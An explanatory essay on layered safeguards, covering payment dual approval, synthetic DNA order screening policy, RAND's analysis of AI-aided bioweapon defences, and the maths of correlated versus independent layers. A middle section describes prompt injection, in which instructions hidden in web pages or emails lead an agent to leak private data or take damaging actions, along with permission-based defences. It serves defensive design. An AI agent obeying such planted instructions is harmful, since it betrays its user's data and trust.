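Deceiving two approvers may not be difficult if they do not judge independently. If a fraudster has a 30 percent chance of deceiving each approver, and they check separately, the fraudster will deceive both 9 percent of the time. If the second trusts the first, the figure stays close to 30 percent. A second approver adds much more protection by telephoning head office on a known number than by joining the same fake call.

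The people who approve a payment can all make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. All three people who approved the payment had misunderstood the same software setting. This was an accident, but a fraudster could also exploit a shared misunderstanding.

Companies have long used dual approval, but its effect on fraud is hard to measure because a payment that the second approver stops may never appear in any statistics. It also does little for individuals, such as victims of romance-baiting, who can send their own savings without anyone else's approval. Business email compromise, the fraud that dual approval suits best, made up about 15 percent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

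### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders check whether the DNA is linked to dangerous organisms or toxins and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening blocks the acquisition step in the same way whether the customer's plan came from an AI, a textbook or a colleague.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, argues that the supply of synthetic DNA is currently the best place to intervene. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of companies and countries supply the more complex orders, which makes this step hard to replace. The argument applies only to engineered pathogens. Screening DNA orders would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, Biopreparat or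 the sender of the anthrax letters, because they did not depend on DNA made to order.

IFP estimates that about 80 percent of commercial suppliers would have to screen orders before the risk fell meaningfully. Sentinel Bio, a DNA security non-profit, has adopted a similar goal for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It also wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If the 90 percent refers to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would fail about 72 percent of the time. This assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen, which is why both organisations want to keep buyers uncertain. A refused order can also be reported to the police, so the risk of being caught may deter buyers whom refusal alone would not.

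In the United States, DNA screening began as a voluntary practice among suppliers and is still only partly compulsory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and the laboratory machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, report flagged orders and screen with software verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that violates it can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

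The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. A future president could also change the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the whole American market, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law in 2027 or 2028.

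An open letter in June 2026 also called for compulsory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies have an interest in safeguards that another industry has to operate, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too.

American law has limited reach abroad. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the world market at 55 percent, well short of 80 percent, although this is a share of sales, not of suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway if the United States required it of companies selling there. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

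It is less clear how well screening works. Researchers have shown that screening software did not reliably catch some dangerous orders, and they then patched the gap. The fix is encouraging, but the software had been less reliable than its users believed. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a broader project, planned for 2024 and 2025, to test how suppliers examine the DNA, check customers and follow up on suspicious orders. NIST will also test suppliers under the new policy.

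Joshua and colleagues, who support screening, say that recent technical advances have made some current forms of it inadequate by themselves. They are working on improvements, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. A block outside the AI model can therefore lose its value as AI improves, even though the AI does not perform the blocked step itself.

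### What an AI agent may do

In the third pathway, unlike the other two, the attacker uses somebody else's AI agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models tend to follow instructions in whatever they read, and cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from anyone else's. An outsider can therefore hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for this problem.

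Stealing data this way requires three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads content from people its user has no reason to trust;
- it can send information out.

If any one is missing, the theft fails. An agent that cannot send anything may still read and follow the hidden instructions, but the data will not reach the thief.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session. Meta defines the properties more broadly than Willison does, counting access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and the ability to change something as well as send messages. The rule therefore also covers an agent that a stranger tricks into deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, either by a person who approves its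 actions or through some other reliable check that the developer provides.

The table gives three of Meta's hypothetical examples. The last column is an inference from Meta's descriptions.

| Agent | What the designer restricts | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Independent action: a person confirms each booking or payment | Bookings made while nobody is watching |
| Web research assistant | Private data: the browser starts without the user's saved sessions | Research that draws on the user's own accounts |
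| Internal coding agent | Untrusted content: a filter selects material by author | Immediate use of material that the filter wrongly rejects |

Of the cases considered here, this one suits architectural separation best because its conditions are permissions rather than skills. Removing a skill such as hacking from a model is difficult, but a designer can withhold a permission without changing the model. For example, a model that can write emails cannot send them if the software around it provides no way to do so. The designer can also list an agent's permissions, whereas a test of a model's skills may miss some.

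The attacker also cannot easily supply the missing access. A criminal who needs working software can get it from another AI company, but an outsider cannot make up for the agent's lack of access to a private inbox, and anyone who already had that access would not need the agent.

Experience with real products supports the approach. Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers found such a weakness in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Closing that route removes one of the three conditions without requiring the model to recognise every deceptive message.

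Filters that try to recognise the messages are weaker than withholding a permission. Willison considers stopping 95 percent of attacks a failing grade in this field, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one of 50 will succeed. Withholding the permission stops all 50, unless the software that enforces it has a flaw.

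A user can accidentally undo this protection by connecting an agent to several tools from different companies that together create all three conditions, and none of the companies can prevent it. Dividing the work between two agents doesn't necessarily help either. If one reads the web and passes its notes to another that has private data and can send messages, the notes may contain the hidden instructions, so the designer has to treat them as untrusted too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a related point about companies that check only whether an agent has a valid login, which may let the agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there.

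Agents are also more useful with all three permissions. Meta concedes that the rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks, where asking for approval would defeat the purpose. People may also approve a warning without reading it, which makes the safeguard ineffective. Companies have a commercial incentive to interrupt users less often. In 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic had made an automatic mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several types of subscription.

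Meta lists harms that the rule does not address, including spam, an agent's own mistakes and help for attackers. Help for attackers matters most here. The rule protects an agent's user from outsiders, but the espionage groups and data thieves described earlier ran their own agents, gave them whatever access they could, and had no reason to follow such a rule. Separating capabilities therefore works best when an outsider tries to take control of someone else's agent. That is quite far from most of the catastrophes people worry about, although a stranger who took control of an agent with access to a large company's systems could do a great deal of damage.

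### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

Some attackers have every capability they need, and blocking one step will not stop them if they control that step themselves. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an argument that state weapons programmes are in this position. The primary analysis is RAND's report RRA4999-1 (lead author Steph Guerra, August 2026).

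The report divides possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology research nearly match America's. A lone attacker with little training may fail if defenders cut off information and materials. A state can mostly get both for itself, so defenders have to persuade it that an attack would not be worthwhile. Ideologically driven groups tend to be hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt, as seems to have been true of Aum Shinrikyo.

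A state already has the capabilities an attack requires, but deterrence can still work because it acts on the intention to attack. RAND proposes nine defences, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) groups by aim: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. The report counts preparing for an outbreak as deterrence, because an attacker has less to gain if the target can contain the disease.

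This seems right about capable states, but deterrence has weaknesses too. The threat of punishment does little to deter a government that expects nobody to trace the attack, and it doesn't prevent accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk.

Harvard's Belfer Center is more pessimistic. In a report from the same month, it argues that both main forms of deterrence, making attacks fail and punishing attackers, are increasingly insufficient as biological capabilities spread beyond state programmes. RAND and the Belfer Center may disagree less than it seems, because RAND does not expect deterrence to work on everyone, and the spread of capabilities mostly adds the kinds of attacker that RAND hopes to block.

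RAND's analysis covers only events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities have confirmed about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, so if scale means deaths, the smallest event it covers would kill about 70 million people, more than a million times the casualty threshold in SB 53. Its conclusion that no single safeguard is enough may not hold for every smaller attack. Acting on that conclusion would also take time, because several of the defences are weaker if the United States acts alone and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

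Restricting biological data also has a drawback, because open data speeds up medical research. Guerra told Axios that legitimate scientists could keep access to the most sensitive data through a tiered system. Such a system would require identifying who is legitimate, a difficulty Anthropic also faces when it vets users.

When an attacker divides work between several companies, as happened with the dating network, each company sees only a fragment. RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies address this by pooling their warning signs. Suppose an AI company and a DNA supplier serve the same 100,000 innocent customers, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of them, leaving it with 1,000 innocent people to investigate. If their errors are independent, only about ten of these customers will be flagged by both. The drawbacks are that some guilty people will be flagged by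 only one company, and that companies have to share information about their customers.

### One strong block or several partial ones

Guerra describes the nine defences as "mutually reinforcing". Defences can reinforce each other by giving the same attacker more chances to fail or by stopping different kinds of attacker. If only one of the nine can stop a particular group, the other eight add no protection against that group.

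When several layers apply to the same attacker, the product rule favours the defender. Three layers that each let through 20 percent of attempts together let through 0.8 percent if they fail independently, compared with 5 percent for a single block that is much stronger than any one of them. Layers also help when somebody finds an unexpected way past one of them, because a defender who relies on a single block then has no protection left.

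Shared weaknesses can remove most of this advantage. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts come from people with something that defeats all three layers, such as a real job at a trusted laboratory. For the other 90 percent, the layers fail independently. If each layer still lets through 20 percent of all attempts, testing them one at a time would give the same results as before. But together they now let through about 10.1 percent of attempts, nearly 13 times as many as if all failures were independent and twice as many as the single strong block. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 10.0 percent.

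AI could be a shared weakness across a supplier's checks if one model helped an attacker forge an identity, write a convincing research plan and answer the supplier's questions. If the attacker were good at only one of these things, the other checks might have stopped them. A physical inspection of the laboratory would be more likely to fail independently of these checks, because the attacker would need a real laboratory to pass it.

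People can also make the layers less independent. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that backup systems can fail from a common cause, and that guards may work less carefully when they know others are on duty. The second person to approve a payment may likewise assume the first has checked it. A defender can look for such problems by testing the layers together.
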